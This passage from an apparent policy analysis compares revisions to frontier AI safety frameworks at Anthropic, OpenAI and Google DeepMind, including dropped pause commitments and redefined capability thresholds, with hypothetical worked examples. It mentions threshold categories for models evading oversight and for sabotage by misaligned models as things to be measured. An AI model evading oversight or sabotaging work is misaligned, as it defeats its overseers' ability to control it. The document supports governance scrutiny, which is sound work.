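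Both changes make the framework stricter, so companies don't seem to be simply lowering their standards as models improve. The exception is the level for evading oversight, which Google moved from critical to tracked. The reviewer thinks this may be the most important tracked level to get right, but calls its definition vague because it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it.

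The boundary between the tracked and critical levels for biological and similar weapons is also unclear. The only difference is whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and Google doesn't explain how to tell them apart. A developer that wanted to avoid the critical level could describe the expected harm as significant. Google could fix this by giving an approximate number of deaths or amount of damage for each word.

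### The charge that thresholds loosen

Critics suspect that companies promise strict action while a threshold is far away, then weaken the promise as their models approach it. Anthropic's pause commitment is their best-known example. GovAI notes that the company's policy kept this commitment from 2023 through version 2.2. Version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026, after 29 months in which it was never used.

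Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the tripwire capabilities, now works at Anthropic. Writing for himself in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he predicts that some people will be upset at the move away from "hard commitments". He replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also concedes that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding.

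*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* goes further, claiming that OpenAI abandons safety promises whenever they become inconvenient. The Decoder mentions reports from shortly before the 2025 revision that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Shorter reviews and fewer promised audits in the same period are at least consistent with this claim.

The developers' main reply is that safety is a collective problem. Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. OpenAI made a related argument in its November proposal for shared limits. According to InfoCom, OpenAI cites its September pause as a choice it had to make without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company wants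 common standards so that developers that prioritise safety don't fall behind.

A lone pause can raise or lower risk, depending on how rivals react. Suppose Larkfield has a quarter of the market. If everyone used models with Larkfield's protections, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would be 0.1 percent, and with its rivals' protections it would be 0.4 percent. The combined risk is then about 0.325 percent. If Larkfield pauses and its customers move to the rivals, the risk rises to 0.4 percent. But if the pause relieves the pressure on the rivals, and they use the time to improve their protections enough to cut their figure to 0.3 percent, the risk falls below where it started. The collective-action argument is based on the first reaction. A public pause by a leading company might persuade governments to act, which would make the second more likely.

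Events since February have tested this only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed important work in 2026 and remained among the leaders, so a company can clearly pause briefly without falling far behind. Pausing until adequate safeguards exist could take years, and no company has tried it.

Anthropic also retained two promises to delay. The first applies if it has a highly capable model, meaning one over its AI research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections. It will then delay until its own protections match theirs.

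These promises don't cover the situation that worries critics most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first promise would not apply because Anthropic's lead would be too small, and the second would not apply because of the careless company. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this adds nothing to the commitment because every company has that freedom.

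The second reply is that measurement is immature. This is a good reason to change tests, and it fits several of Anthropic's changes, but it is a much weaker reason to remove a response. If Larkfield became less sure where the danger level was, it would lower the trigger under its own cost rule and keep the evaluation. A developer that can't tell whether a model is over a threshold has more reason to prepare in case it is.

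### Which revisions fit the charge

| Revision | Developer's reason | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication threshold becomes a checkpoint (Anthropic, 2024) | The threat model was wrong | Plausible, but the changelog gives no evidence |
| Argued case replaces preset tests (Anthropic, 2024) | Tests go out of date | Sound for the tests, with a real loss of accountability |
| Persuasion removed (OpenAI, 2025) | It doesn't fit the definition of severe harm | Weak, since a narrower category could have fitted |
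| Entry-level research threshold dropped (Anthropic, February 2026) | Part of a wider rewrite | Fits the charge |
| Pause commitment dropped (Anthropic, February 2026) | Competitors might not pause | Fits both accounts |
| Doubling defined more narrowly (Anthropic, April and July 2026) | The wording was ambiguous | Mostly sound |
| Tracked levels and stronger security added (Google DeepMind, April 2026) | To catch risks earlier | Contradicts the charge, apart from the level for evading oversight |

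The entry-level threshold fits the charge because Anthropic removed it just as its models came close enough to make it hard to tell whether they had crossed it. The charge is weakened by a separate row on sabotage that version 3.0 added, which covers models with only moderate autonomy and so may apply even earlier. But the old policy required Anthropic to argue that it had dealt with the dangers from misaligned models. The new policy recommends that the whole industry make this argument, which Anthropic expects to do but doesn't guarantee.

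The pause commitment is a harder case. Anthropic's reason for changing it concerns competitors, so its response was the right part to change, and it kept the biology threshold. Yet it was acting on a forecast, since it said that the situation it feared, in which one company stops while careless ones advance, "has not yet arisen". Changing the rule early is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise, so the critics are right that the promise gave less protection than it appeared to.

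Anthropic clarified "doubling" twice, both times choosing the reading that makes the threshold harder to reach. Its decision in November that it had met the threshold, before anyone had measured a clear doubling, is good evidence that the clarifications were not the gradual loosening they would otherwise appear to be.

Some revisions make a threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help a team make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. Now a model must be able to substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as harmful as COVID-19. A model that helped a great deal without replacing a specialist could therefore reach the old threshold but not the new one, while a model that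 replaced a specialist for a somewhat less deadly weapon could reach only the new one. Readers can't tell from the changelog which change matters more, because its one-line explanation is that the new wording better tracks the threat.

### Checking a revision

A developer can make its good revisions easier to recognise by publishing the reasons for them in advance. Larkfield could state now which findings would lead it to raise or lower its biology threshold. It could also publish each draft for a month before adopting it. Readers found two unclear passages in Anthropic's version 3.0, and the company corrected them within six weeks. Publishing a draft first could have let it fix both before the policy took effect, but Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before its effective date. Revisions that tighten a policy needn't wait for comments, since a delay would leave a known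 gap open.

Readers also need a marked-up text showing what changed. Anthropic supplies one for several of its minor updates, but its list of versions has none for 3.0, the largest revision. Marking up a complete rewrite would produce mostly crossed-out pages, so a table would work better, with each old commitment on the left and its replacement, or the word "removed", on the right. Such a table would have made it obvious that the threshold for entry-level research was missing.

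People outside the product team should approve changes to thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the Board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. This is better than letting managers approve their own changes, although the two people who propose revisions also approve each Risk Report. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google's framework doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Formal approval may also have little effect in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses doubt that OpenAI's advisory group or board would successfully oppose its leaders. Larkfield could require approval from at least one reviewer who owns no shares in the company and whom it can't dismiss.

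The most informative check is to apply the old and new thresholds to the same models. Suppose Larkfield wants to count a model as dangerous only if it triples volunteers' success, where the old rule required a doubling. It has trial results for three models:

| Model | Plausible increase in success | Finding under the old rule | Finding under the new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4 | 0.8 to 1.6 times | Below | Below |
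| L5 | 0.7 to 2.6 times | Not ruled out | Below |
| L6 | 2.3 to 4.1 times | Over | Not ruled out |

The new rule would clear L5 with no new evidence about L5, and it would turn a definite finding on L6 into an uncertain one. The revision may still be right, since a doubling may have been too strict a threshold. But these changes show which safeguards depend on the revision, and Larkfield would have to defend it with evidence about attackers and laboratories. Until the outside reviewer accepts that evidence, Larkfield should keep judging L5 and L6 by the old rule and apply the new one only to models it hasn't yet begun to train.
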